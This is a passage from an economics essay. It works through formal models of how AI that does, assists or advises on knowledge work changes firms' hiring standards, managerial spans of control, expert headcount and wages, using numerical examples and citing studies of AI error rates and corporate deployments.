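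unless the minimum level of knowledge, x = a, takes effect earlier, in which case the span starts to widen sooner. This turning point is above zero only if c is less than k/(k + 2w), which is the same as x0 being below one half. For augmentation the turning point is

g = ((k + 2w)c − k) / ((k + 2w)(c − v − e·c))

and it is above zero only if c is greater than k/(k + 2w).

Xu and colleagues note in their proof for automation that the span widens throughout when c is above k/(k + 2w). For a version of the augmentation model where the error rate falls as the AI improves, they state as a formal result that the span widens throughout when c is below that value. The abstract and summary of findings omit this qualification. The paper's graphs don't show it either. The automation graph uses a firm with an x0 of 0.41 and the augmentation graph uses one with an x0 of 0.65, so the span narrows first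 in both.

Even where the span narrows, it may not narrow by much. The largest possible fall, as a share of the original span, is (1 − 2x0)². That is 3.5% in Firm A, which would be hard to detect in real data, and 9% in Firm B, though it would be 36% in a firm whose juniors could solve only a fifth of problems alone. However, the narrowing can persist through large improvements in AI. Firm A's span returns to its original level when the AI can do about half of all problems, and Firm B's when augmentation closes about 88% of the junior's knowledge gap.

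These results assume that the firm has already replaced its juniors with people of the ideal knowledge level. A firm that has just bought the AI still has its old staff, so x is unchanged and the span moves differently. Automation then removes junior work and leaves expert work as it was, so the span narrows in any firm. It would be 2.74 in Firm A at a = 0.3 and 3.13 in Firm B at a = 0.2. Augmentation saves expert time and widens the span in any firm, to 4.52 in Firm B at g = 0.4.

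Hiring less knowledgeable juniors would lower Firm B's span from 4.52 to 3.25 but cut its costs by only about 1%, so the firm would have little reason to hurry. The model has no time dimension, and Xu and colleagues leave the transition to future research. The results with unchanged staff may be the better guide to the first years after adoption.

A firm can also have fewer experts when its span narrows. Under automation, each problem needs (1 − x)c of expert time. Since x rises and c stays the same, the number of experts per unit of output falls at every stage. When Firm A's span narrows to 3.25, it has 19% fewer juniors and 16% fewer experts. Xu and colleagues suggest that demand for senior expertise may hold steady or rise in the early stages of AI use, and they describe expert demand as largely unchanged when automation begins. That is roughly right for a firm whose juniors know very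 little, but not for Firm A.

Under augmentation, the number of juniors per problem stays constant, so a narrower span means more experts. Firm B needs 10% more of them at g = 0.4. Its experts spend less time on the average problem they receive, but juniors now bring them 49% of problems instead of 35%.

These headcounts hold only if the firm's output is fixed. Spans and knowledge levels don't depend on output, because a firm with twice as many problems needs twice as many people of each kind. Automation at a = 0.3 raises Firm A's profit on each problem from 0.49 to 0.55, which gives it a reason to take on more work. Output would have to grow by 19% for the firm to need as many experts as before, and by 23% for it to need as many juniors. At a = 0.8, output would have to double to preserve the junior jobs and triple to preserve the expert ones.

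### How often the AI is wrong

Xu and colleagues treat an AI's error rate as independent of what it can do, so an AI may learn to handle harder problems without making fewer mistakes. Their main evidence is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which compared models of different sizes and amounts of training within several families. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not safely trust even the larger, more heavily trained models on any range of easy questions.

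That study is more than two years old, but current models still differ in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most right, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it is wrong on about 22% of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and gives a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. These figures imply that it is right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%, less than a quarter as often as Claude Fable 5.1.

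From one generation to the next, though, knowledge and reliability often improve together. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions needing a web search, and 35% lower on questions answered from memory. When Artificial Analysis (2025) first published its test, the best model gave a wrong answer to 28% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of, for example, declining to answer. The best rate is now 4%, although the questions have changed.

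Some kinds of error have been harder to reduce. Programmers download ready-made pieces of software, called packages, to build on, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models in use in early 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best model in an earlier study of 2024 models also had a rate of 3.6%, so the best result had not improved in two years.

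*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) finds a similar contrast between kinds of error across model sizes. When a programming request was impossible in theory, the smallest models went along with it 84% of the time and the largest 32%. When a request relied on something plausible that didn't exist, the drop was smaller, from 88% to 61%. The prompts were designed to trap the models, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary use.

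Consistency has also lagged behind accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but models that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

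So treating the AI's error rate as independent of its reach fairly describes the models a firm can choose between today, but doesn't predict well how they will change. Xu and colleagues also consider a version where the error rate falls as the AI's reach grows, and the main effects on junior knowledge keep their direction. The size of the effects can change a good deal. If Firm A's AI were wrong 2% of the time instead of 10%, the span at a = 0.8 would be 8.8 instead of 5.2, but at a = 0.3 it would still be 3.25.

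An error rate of 10% is within the range of recent measurements. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 simple questions, and the five best got 2% to 4% of them wrong in a single try. The researchers chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, which should raise these rates. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to a firm that drafts contracts. The models usually did not signal their mistakes. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14%, and Anthropic's in 39%.

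The automation model also assumes that the AI answers only the easiest problems, which it can solve, and leaves the rest to people. But of the Artificial Analysis questions that Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get right, it answered about 69% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. Suppose that Firm A's AI, with a reach of 0.3, also gave worthless answers to the other 700 problems, and that juniors had to check those too. The extra checks would take 210 days and bring total junior work to 1,024 days, more than the firm needed without AI. An AI that leaves the problems it can't solve to people may therefore be worth more to the firm than one that can solve a few more problems.

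### Who does the checking, and how well

The model assumes that people check everything and never miss an error. Xu and colleagues think their predictions are sharpest for work such as software, law and financial analysis, where answers are usually either right or wrong and mistakes are expensive. They expect weaker effects in design or marketing, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

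Many firms don't check everything. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers usually review a coding assistant's suggestions, whereas a customer-service chatbot's replies reach customers unreviewed. Whether checks are worth the time depends on what an error costs. In Firm A at a = 0.3, skipping the check and any redoing saves 0.38 of a junior's day per AI output, worth about 0.13. If one output in ten is wrong, skipping the checks is worthwhile unless an error costs the firm more than about 1.3 times the value of a finished problem. If one in fifty is wrong, that threshold rises to about 5.6 times. As AI becomes more reliable, firms will find it harder to justify checking everything, except where an error can do serious damage.

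People also make mistakes when they check. In Kelly and colleagues' study, human volunteers working with pen and paper got about 9% of the final set of questions wrong, even though the researchers had kept these questions because most people could solve them. Checkers' attention may also fade when errors are rare. Xu and colleagues cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who show that keeping human checkers alert can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In the model, v would then rise as e fell, and paying for vigilance would use up some of the gain from a more reliable AI.

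A firm could instead have a second AI do part of the checking. Suppose this reduces the human time per check from 0.3 of a day to 0.1. Under automation, juniors then have even less work, so the firm wants juniors with even more knowledge. Firm B loses its expert layer at a reach of 0.43 instead of 0.56, and Firm A at 0.72 instead of 0.96. Under augmentation, the second AI saves the experts' time. In Firm A at g = 0.5, junior knowledge falls to 0.26 instead of 0.35, and the span widens to 4.18 instead of 3.59. In Firm B, as g approaches 1, the span approaches 6.5 instead of 3.8. Faster checking also doubles the highest error rate at which augmentation is worthwhile in Firm A, from 0.4 to 0.8.

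The one-half condition stays the same because v affects the span only through x. Easier checking only moves the firm further along the same curve.

How well an AI can do this job is less clear. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for assessment in medical education, running each model three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. A firm can notice a checker that breaks down much more easily than one that overlooks the same mistakes as the AI it is checking, and different models tend to fail in the same places. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question in one group of four closely related questions, while the other three caused few failures.

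For Firm A at a = 0.3, the second AI saves 0.2 of a junior's day on each output, which is worth about 0.07 of the value of a finished problem. If the second AI misses a tenth of the errors, one output in a hundred goes out with an error, and the firm gains as long as each of those errors costs it less than about seven times the value of a finished problem. If the second AI misses half of the errors, the firm gains only if each one costs it less than about 1.4 times that value.

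## The same firm with AI in the expert's role

Firms A and B could also leave junior work as it is and use AI to handle juniors' questions. The AI can answer in the expert's place or help her answer faster. In Xu and colleagues' model, both arrangements lead the firm to hire juniors who know less, but the span of control changes differently in each.

### When the AI answers the questions

Suppose the AI can advise on problems of difficulty up to a. A junior solves problems up to x by herself. For problems between x and a, she follows the AI's guidance, and an expert then checks her work and corrects it if necessary. Problems harder than a go straight to an expert, as before.

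As when AI helps juniors, each problem solved with its guidance takes up, on average,

q = v + e·c

of expert time. With v = 0.3 and e = 0.1, q is 0.35 in Firm A and 0.38 in Firm B. Profit per problem is

profit = 1 − (w + kx²/2) − (w + k/2)[(1 − a)c + (a − x)q]

Junior pay rises with x at the rate kx. In return, the junior solves some problems alone that she would otherwise have solved with the AI, which saves expert time worth (w + k/2)q for each unit of x. The two rates are equal at

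x = (k + 2w)q / (2k)

This is 0.28 in Firm A and 0.31 in Firm B, down from 0.41 and 0.65.

The AI's reach, a, does not appear in this formula because a little more junior knowledge only moves the boundary between what a junior does alone and what she does with the AI. A longer reach moves the boundary between the AI and the experts. If a rises from 0.6 to 0.8, experts get fewer hard questions, but an easy problem still takes q of their time when a junior needs the AI for it. The firm therefore lowers its hiring standard when it adopts the AI and changes it again only if checks become faster or errors rarer.

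Adoption pays only if q is less than c, which is the same limit on errors as for an AI that helps juniors. The AI also needs enough reach. Xu and colleagues' formula for the minimum reach works out as the midpoint between the old and new knowledge levels:

a > (x0 + x)/2

The midpoint is 0.35 in Firm A and 0.48 in Firm B.

To see why, take a problem of difficulty z. Extending the junior's knowledge to cover it costs kz. Asking an expert costs (w + k/2)c, which equals kx0, and using the AI costs (w + k/2)q, which equals kx. On problems between x and a, the firm saves k(z − x), because the AI is cheaper than junior knowledge. On problems between a and x0, it loses k(x0 − z), because juniors used to solve these themselves and now take them to an expert. The firm can't avoid this loss by hiring juniors who know only the harder material, since in the model anyone who can solve a hard problem can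 also solve all the easier ones. The gains and losses cancel when a is halfway between x and x0. When a is above that midpoint, profit is higher than before AI by k(x0 − x) times the distance from a to the midpoint.

### Why the span drops

Counting only people, the span is now

span = 1 / ((1 − a)c + (a − x)q)

The table again shows experts per 1,000 problems. The number of juniors stays at 1,000 throughout.

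| | Junior's knowledge, x | Experts | Span (people only) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A**, no AI | 0.41 | 297 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| On adoption, a = 0.35 | 0.28 | 348 | 2.87 | 0.49 |
| a = 0.8 | 0.28 | 280 | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| a close to 1 | 0.28 | 250 | 3.99 | 0.55 |
| **Firm B**, no AI | 0.65 | 280 | 3.57 | 0.40 |
| On adoption, a = 0.48 | 0.31 | 481 | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| a = 0.8 | 0.31 | 347 | 2.88 | 0.49 |
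| a close to 1 | 0.31 | 263 | 3.81 | 0.54 |

Firm B needs 72% more experts when it adopts the AI. Its old juniors brought 350 of every 1,000 problems to an expert. The new ones bring 520 that are too hard for the AI, plus 171 that they finished with the AI's guidance but that somebody has to check. The span returns to its old level only when a reaches about 0.96. In Firm A, whose old juniors knew less, it recovers at about 0.69.

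A profit-maximising firm accepts this because it cares about total cost, and a wide span is only one way to keep that down. In Firm B, a junior's pay falls from 0.42 to 0.29. On adoption, paying the extra experts uses up the whole saving, so profit is unchanged. At a = 0.8, it uses up only a third of the saving, and profit is 0.09 higher than without AI, even though the span is still narrower.

This result depends on the new juniors. At a = 0.48, the AI can answer only questions that Firm B's old juniors never needed to ask, so the firm would gain nothing if it kept them. If Firm B kept its old juniors until a reached 0.8, its span would be 4.61, wider than before AI. Replacing them would then narrow the span to 2.88 and cut total costs by about 8%. The saving was only about 1% when AI assisted the juniors, so the firm has a much stronger reason to change its hiring here.

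Every firm's span of control narrows as soon as it adopts AI to answer juniors' questions, because experts' workload per problem rises by (x0 − x)(c + q)/2, which is always positive. If the AI helps juniors or does their work instead, the span narrows at first in some firms and widens from the start in others.

But the drop depends on how the firm acquires the AI. In the main model, the AI is free and has a given reach. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues let the firm choose the reach and pay an amount that rises with its square. The firm doesn't buy AI that would barely pay for itself. The shortest reach worth buying is x0 + x, twice the midpoint, which is 0.69 in Firm A and 0.96 in Firm B. At that reach the span equals its old level, so it doesn't drop, and it widens as AI gets cheaper.

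That result depends on the assumed cost. If the cost rose with the cube of the reach instead, Firm B would start at a reach of 0.72 and its span would still fall, to 2.63. A firm that subscribes to a vendor's product has to take whatever reach the vendor offers, and that case is closer to the main model.

Xu and colleagues also consider an AI that errs less often as its reach grows. Juniors' knowledge then keeps falling after adoption, and the span can keep narrowing for a while. With the numbers used here, the span keeps narrowing only if the AI, when adopted, is wrong more than about a quarter of the time in Firm A or a third of the time in Firm B.

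### Question-answering systems in real firms

Xu and colleagues' example of an AI that answers juniors' questions is Lilli, the internal system of the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey (2023) described it as a way to find the most relevant research and the right experts, a task that typically took even senior staff two weeks of reading and networking. About a year after the launch, McKinsey reported that 72% of the firm was active on the system and that staff entered more than 500,000 prompts a month. Staff reported saving up to 30% of the time they spent searching for and synthesising knowledge.

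An AI system's ability to name the right expert doesn't fit the model. It may bring that expert more questions, including from people who would not have known whom to ask. It also makes it easier to match problems with specialists, which in Garicano's account weakens the reason for a knowledge hierarchy.

Lilli can also augment an expert's work. An associate partner told McKinsey that he used it to look for weaknesses in an argument before meetings. By 2025, consultants were also using it to draft proposals and make slides, and Fortune (2025) reported that it could take over at least some of the tasks junior employees typically do. The model predicts that the firm will want more knowledgeable juniors if Lilli is mainly used to do junior work, and less knowledgeable ones if the other uses dominate. Adoption figures for the system as a whole can't show which use dominates.

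The ride-hailing company Uber has an assistant with a narrower purpose, Genie, which answers engineers' questions in place of an on-call engineer. Engineers ask these questions in hundreds of chat channels. According to Uber, the same questions kept coming up because the documentation was scattered, and each one could take several rounds of waiting. Uber (2024) reported that Genie had answered over 70,000 questions, with a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9%, and had saved an estimated 13,000 engineering hours, or about 11 minutes per question.

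If the AI in Firms A and B settled 49% of the questions that the new juniors asked, its reach would be about 0.63 in Firm A and 0.65 in Firm B. The spans would be 3.3 and 2.4, both narrower than without AI. So if a firm has also lowered its hiring standard, a system can save a good deal of expert time per question and still leave the span narrower than it was without AI.

Software engineers may be a favourable case, since they can often find out whether an answer works by trying it. Suppose juniors in Firm B could catch every error this way without spending any time on it, and went to an expert only when the AI was wrong. Then q would be e·c, or 0.08. The span would still drop to 1.9 on adoption, but it would recover at a reach of 0.72 and approach 13.4 as a neared 1. If an expert checks everything, it approaches only 3.8. How flat the firm eventually becomes depends much more on checking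 time than on how many questions the AI can answer.

As with junior work, the model assumes that the AI leaves questions it can't answer to people. At the software company Slack, each team can set its support bot to respond only when the bot finds documents similar enough to the question. Even so, Slack reported that users gave five stars to only 30% of interactions, although a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong.

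### When the AI helps the expert answer

In the other arrangement, juniors still ask an expert, and the AI saves a share g of the time she needs to answer. When its output is wrong, she has to work out the answer in the usual way, which takes c. Her average time per question becomes

c' = (1 − g + e)c

Adoption is worthwhile if the AI's error rate, e, is less than g, the share of the expert's time it saves. An AI that is wrong one time in ten has to save more than a tenth of the expert's time. A more capable AI can be wrong more often here and still be worth adopting, whereas the limit on errors for an AI that advises juniors directly is the same however capable it is.

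The rest of the model is the same as without AI, except that c' replaces c, so x is x0(1 − g + e). In Firm B, with e = 0.1, the span narrows from 3.57 to 3.25 as g rises to 0.33, where juniors solve half of all problems alone. The span then widens, returning to 3.57 at g = 0.56, reaching 5.2 at g = 0.8, and approaching 13.4 as g approaches 1. Firm A's juniors already solve fewer than half of problems alone, so its span widens from the start and reaches 4.4 at g = 0.5.

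The widest of these spans may be too wide, because the formula has no separate term for checking. An expert who receives a draft from an AI has to read it before she passes it on. If that takes 0.3 of a day, as checks do elsewhere in the model, g can't exceed 0.4 in Firm A or 0.625 in Firm B. At those limits, c' equals q and the spans are 3.99 and 3.81, the same as when the AI answers every question itself. Spans of five or more in Firm B require an expert to handle an AI's draft faster than she can check an AI-guided answer.

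The Spanish bank BBVA is an example of a firm where experts have to check the AI's work. A team of nine lawyers handles more than 40,000 legal questions a year that customers ask branch managers. According to OpenAI, whose software the bank uses, the lawyers used to research and write every answer from scratch, but an AI assistant now writes the drafts. BBVA says a person reviews every answer before it goes to the branch manager.

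BBVA also says that a task that once took hours now takes minutes, but the average question can't have taken hours. If nine lawyers each work about 1,700 hours a year, they have at most 23 minutes per question, even if they do nothing else. The average saving must therefore be at most 23 minutes, although it may still be a large share of the time spent on each question. BBVA describes the benefit as faster and better first answers, and more time for strategic work. The model holds output fixed, so it leaves out the time that the lawyers put into better service and other tasks.

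OpenAI (2025) reports that an assistant used by more than 3,000 employees at the bank's Peruvian business cut the time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to about one, a fall of 87%. If expert time fell by the same share after accounting for errors, so that g − e was 0.87, Firm B's span would widen to about 10. Any time staff later spent on wrong answers would reduce the saving.

### The four placements compared

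The table brings together the firm's four options. The last column assumes v = 0.3 and e = 0.1.

| What the AI does | Who checks | Knowledge the firm wants from juniors | Path of the span as AI improves | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does junior work | Juniors | More, rising with the AI's reach | Narrows first only if juniors solved fewer than half of problems alone before AI | One layer of people who know everything |
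| Helps juniors | Experts | Less, falling as AI gain rises | Narrows first only if juniors solved more than half alone | Two layers, span 4.0 in Firm A and 3.8 in Firm B |
| Answers juniors' questions | Experts | Less, in a single drop on adoption | Drops on adoption in every firm, then widens | Two layers, with the same spans of 4.0 and 3.8 |
| Helps experts answer | Experts, as they use it | Less, falling as AI gain rises | Narrows first only if juniors solved more than half alone | Two layers, with the same spans if reading a draft takes as long as a check |

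The single drop in the third row assumes that the error rate doesn't change with reach. The entry for AI that helps juniors also leaves out any speed gain on work they could already do. Such a gain can reverse the fall in the knowledge the firm wants.

For an AI of a given reach, doing junior work is more profitable in this model than answering questions. At a = 0.8, Firm A makes a profit of 0.68 if the AI does junior work and 0.54 if it only advises. An adviser saves some junior pay and expert time, whereas an AI that does the work saves most of a junior's day on each problem it handles. A firm with a free choice would therefore tend to use AI in the one role that raises the standard juniors must meet. Xu and colleagues don't assume that firms have a free choice, since regulation, liability, older systems and the skills of existing staff limit where they can use AI. An AI may also be able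 to advise on a task that it can't carry out.

### Should firms wait before they flatten?

Xu and colleagues advise firms against removing managers in anticipation of what AI will do later, calling this "counterproductive." They warn that firms that cut managers too soon will lack people to handle exceptions and check quality.

The figures support this advice only for some firms. Firm B needs up to 10% more experts when AI helps either juniors or experts, and 72% more when AI answers the questions. Firm A needs 17% more when AI answers the questions, but fewer from the start in the other three cases. When AI does junior work, the number of experts per problem falls from the start in both firms. A firm that uses AI this way and has steady output could start reducing its expert layer immediately, provided it also hires the more knowledgeable juniors it needs under the model.

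None of the four placements raises the need for experts if the firm keeps its existing juniors and produces the same output. The increase comes entirely from hiring people who know less. The model therefore supports the narrower warning that a firm shouldn't cut its experts while lowering the knowledge it expects of juniors.

Doing both can be costly. Suppose Firm B adopts an AI that answers questions at a = 0.6 and hires the less knowledgeable juniors, but keeps its original 280 experts per 1,000 problems instead of the 431 it now needs. If the experts do the quicker checks first, they run out of time with 188 problems unsolved. The firm saves 0.10 per problem on expert pay but loses 0.19 per problem in output. A manager who looked only at the AI's answers might miss this loss, because the unsolved problems are the ones the AI didn't handle.

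A field experiment gives some reason to think that experts can stay busy even when the staff don't change. In *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, researchers randomly assigned 42 teams (316 employees) at a European technology services firm to work with or without an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. Technical support specialists gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge, while sales staff gained the most in the number of projects they carried out.

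The model doesn't predict this, because with the same juniors and the same amount of work, nobody should have more reason to consult a specialist than before. The study attributes it to AI making it easier for people in different roles to work together and making what each person knows more useful to others. That supports caution about cutting specialists, though for a different reason from Xu and colleagues'. However, people who are central in a network aren't necessarily short of time, and three months is too short to show how a firm would change its hiring.

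The advice about middle managers also goes beyond the model. Xu and colleagues use the expert to represent the part of a middle manager's job that involves handling exceptions and checking quality. But the firm they model has only two layers, so they can't show what happens when a firm removes one of several layers of managers, and they leave taller hierarchies to future research.

Another difficulty is the supply of experts. In the model, a firm can hire any number of people who know everything, at a fixed wage. But many real firms promote their experts from among the juniors, and Firm B would need 72% more experts just as its juniors came to know less than half as much. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) is a study of system administrators, who traditionally built their skill through repetition, troubleshooting and mistakes.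 Those in the study used AI mainly for routine work such as adjusting scripts, and increasingly judged and corrected its output instead of devising solutions. According to the study, less hands-on practice may erode the expertise they need to check the AI.

If many firms compete for the same experts, the experts' pay will also rise. A 10% increase would raise the reach at which Firm B adopts the AI from 0.48 to 0.53, because the new arrangement relies more on experts than the old one.

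## A whole economy in which AI is a co-worker or only an adviser

Firms A and B could hire any number of experts at a fixed wage, but in a whole economy the number of experts is limited, so firms that want more of them have to outbid each other. Ide and Talamàs model this competition in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025). In their model, wages adjust until everyone has work and no firm makes a profit, so they can work out how AI affects pay as well as the shape of firms.

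They compare autonomous AI, which can take on work by itself and also advise people, with advisory AI, which can only advise and which they call non-autonomous.

### Who becomes a junior and who becomes an expert

People in this economy differ in their knowledge, x, and can't acquire more. Someone who works alone finishes a share x of her problems, so she produces x on average. If she works as a junior, each question she asks takes c of an expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. An expert with knowledge 0.9 can't help with the hardest tenth of problems, unlike the experts in Firms A and B, who could solve everything.

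An expert has time to help

n(x) = 1/(c(1 − x))

juniors with knowledge x, which is the same span formula as before. Her team finishes every problem that lies within her own knowledge, s, so it produces n(x)s. Competition pairs the most knowledgeable experts with the most knowledgeable juniors. Those juniors ask few questions, so one expert can help many of them, and extra knowledge at the top is worth more in a large team.

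The figures below assume an even spread of knowledge from 0 to 1 and a help time of c = 0.5, as in Ide and Talamàs's graphs. Everyone below some cutoff t works as a junior and everyone above it as an expert. For each person in the economy, juniors ask t − t²/2 questions, and experts have 1 − t units of time to answer them:

0.5(t − t²/2) = 1 − t

The solution is a cutoff of t = 3 − √5, or about 0.76, so about a quarter of people are experts. The least knowledgeable expert helps two juniors who know nothing, while the top expert helps about 8.5 juniors whose knowledge is just below the cutoff. Pay runs from 0.36 at the bottom to 1.58 at the top. Everyone earns more than she could produce alone, so nobody works independently. Some people would do so only if c were above 0.75.

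### AI agents as co-workers

Autonomous AI turns computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge, a. Each agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. This allows five kinds of firm:

- one person working alone
- one AI agent working alone
- a human expert with human juniors
- a human expert with AI agents as juniors
- an AI adviser with human juniors

No firm uses AI in both layers, because the adviser would fail on exactly the same problems as the juniors.

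Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more AI agents than people can work with. The remaining agents work alone, and each produces an output of *a*. The rent for every agent is therefore *a*, because a firm that wants one as a junior or an adviser has to match what the agent would produce alone.

At that rent, experts stop hiring juniors who know more than the AI. A person with knowledge x can produce x alone, so she won't work for less. An expert with knowledge s who pays each junior x keeps n(x)(s − x) = (s − x)/(c(1 − x)), which falls as x rises. The expert earns more with AI agents, which know less than those juniors but also cost less.

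The outcome depends on how a compares with the old cutoff of 0.76. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI junior, and advanced if it has that of a pre-AI expert. The table applies their formulas to one example of each. Because knowledge is evenly spread, each range also shows the share of people in that role.

| | Before AI | Basic AI, a = 0.425 | Advanced AI, a = 0.85 |
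|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors with an AI adviser | None | None | 0 to 0.35 |
| Juniors with a human expert | 0 to 0.76 | 0 to 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Independent producers | None | 0.43 to 0.53 | None |
| Experts who help people | 0.76 to 1 | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Experts who oversee AI agents | None | 0.70 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Top expert's span, AI agents counted | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Top expert's span, people only | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
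| People who earn more than before AI | | Above 0.61 | Below 0.63 and above 0.95 |

An expert's pay can rise even as her span narrows. With basic AI, the top expert replaces 8.5 people with 3.5 agents, and her pay rises from 1.58 to 2. Each junior produced 1 with her help and cost 0.81, which left her 0.19. An agent also produces 1 with her help but costs only 0.425, which leaves her 0.575.

Cheap agents make experts more valuable, and the share of people in expert roles rises from 24% to 47%. The newcomers are the more knowledgeable of the former juniors, and moving up doesn't always pay. Someone with knowledge 0.55 earned 0.66 as a junior and earns 0.57 as an expert. Everyone who becomes an independent producer also loses, since before AI she earned more than she could produce alone. (A December 2024 version by Ide and Talamàs states that everyone above 0.48 gains in this example. That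 can't be right, because people with knowledge 0.48 work independently, and their pay falls from 0.61 to 0.48.)

People who remain juniors get worse help because the best experts now oversee agents and the newly promoted ones know less than any expert did before. A junior who knows nothing used to get help from an expert with knowledge 0.76 and now gets it from one with knowledge 0.53. The new expert costs less, 0.27 per junior instead of 0.41, but the saving only partly offsets the loss from worse help, so the junior's pay falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

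Among people who were already experts, spans of control widen for those with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.93, whose former human juniors knew less than the AI or than their new juniors. Spans narrow for the top 7%, whose former juniors knew more than the AI.

Advanced AI instead turns experts with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 into juniors, because they now know less than an AI agent. The pay of someone with knowledge 0.8 falls from 0.89 to 0.82. Every remaining expert's span widens because her juniors, human or AI, now know more.

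The least knowledgeable third of people get an AI adviser. Someone who knows nothing earns 0.425, up from 0.36 before AI. Advice has become cheaper, so everyone with knowledge below 0.63 earns more, even though only those below 0.19 get a more knowledgeable adviser than they had. For example, a junior with knowledge 0.5 used to rely on an expert with knowledge 0.95 who earned 1.31. She now relies on one with knowledge 0.89 who earns about 1, and her own pay rises slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64.

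The shift between these two cases begins before AI counts as advanced. With these numbers, AI starts to advise people once a passes two-thirds, and the least knowledgeable people earn more than before AI once a passes 0.71. The top expert earns 2 for any a below 1. As a approaches 1, she oversees more and more agents (200 at a = 0.99) and handles the few problems they can't solve. If a reaches 1, the agents have no problems to pass to her, so she becomes a perfect substitute for an agent and earns 1, less than before AI.

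The same AI can also be basic in one country and advanced in another. If poorer communications raised c from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoff between juniors and experts before AI would fall from 0.76 to 0.68. AI with a = 0.7 would be above the cutoff in the country with poor communications, where it would push people out of expert roles, and below the cutoff in the other country, where it would push people into those roles.

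These spans include AI agents because Ide and Talamàs treat an agent as interchangeable with a person of equal knowledge. In payroll data, which leave agents out, the top experts would appear to have no staff, and the largest teams would belong to experts who still help people. Those teams would have about 3.5 juniors if AI is basic and 13.3 if it is advanced, compared with 8.5 before AI.

Evidence of this kind of reorganisation is thin. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Matthew Beane and Callen Anthony in investment banking, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over work that had involved the juniors. They also cite a survey by Litera, a legal technology company, in which most of the more than 200 mergers lawyers surveyed agreed that automating work such as document review lets junior lawyers do more complex work. Both findings fit the predictions for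 basic AI, but the survey dates from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Neither source measures pay, on which the model's predictions differ most.

### AI that can only advise

Suppose now that AI can't take on work, either because it isn't good enough at acting alone or because the law forbids it. Agents can then no longer work alone or as juniors, only as advisers. There are more of them than people need, so some computing power sits idle. Its owners would accept any rent above zero, so competition between them drives the rent down to zero.

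This has a large effect on pay at the bottom. If r is the rent for an agent, a firm with an AI adviser and juniors with knowledge x makes a profit of n(x)(a − w) − r, where w is each junior's pay. Competition brings this to zero, so

w = a − rc(1 − x)

With autonomous AI, r equals a, so at a = 0.85 a junior who knows nothing earns 0.85 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.425. With advisory AI, r is zero and she earns the full 0.85, twice as much.

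The least knowledgeable people gain the most because they ask the most questions. Free advice saves a junior ac(1 − x) compared with autonomous AI at the same a. This saving is 0.425 if she knows nothing and half that if she can solve half of her problems. She also no longer competes with AI agents for junior work. In this example, 73% of people use the AI adviser, and they all earn 0.85 regardless of how much they know.

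When AI can only advise, the top expert loses the cheap agents that made her knowledge valuable. Free advice also raises the pay that her human juniors can demand. She earns 1.24, compared with 2 under autonomous AI and 1.58 before AI. Ide and Talamàs note, however, that in other examples the most knowledgeable gain from advisory AI, relative to having no AI.

The effect on the hierarchy is just as strong. Whenever firms use advisory AI, it moves people out of expert roles and widens the span of every remaining expert. Nobody uses it if a is below 0.36, which is what the least knowledgeable people earned before AI. At a = 0.85, only about 2% of people are still experts, and their spans range from 7.5 to about 112.

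These extreme spans depend on the assumption that firms have at most two layers, so a junior who asks the AI can't then take the problem to a person. In a real firm she usually could. If she asked the AI first, without using any time, and then one layer of human experts, experts would make up about 7% of people, with spans from 13 to 29. Someone who knows nothing would earn 0.86, about the same as before, but the top expert would earn 1.87, more than she did before AI. Advisory AI would then benefit her too, because it would screen out her juniors' easier questions. She would still prefer autonomous AI, which can also do junior work for her.

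Ide and Talamàs use the contrast between the two kinds of AI to explain why some studies find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, while others find that it helps the most skilled workers most. Studies in the first group mostly examined assistants, and the results in the second may reflect AI that does routine work. In later slides, Ide and Talamàs ask researchers to take account of AI's autonomy, since they can't tell from a system's capability alone which effect to expect.

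### What a limit on autonomy would cost

Ide and Talamàs write that a government that limited AI to advice would face a trade-off between output and inequality. They don't estimate its size, but the table does for the two examples, assuming the usual limit of two layers and enough computing power to run 2.5 AI agents for every person. Total pay and output are per person.

| | Pay at x = 0 | Pay at x = 1 | Total pay | Total output | People in expert roles |
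|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 24% |
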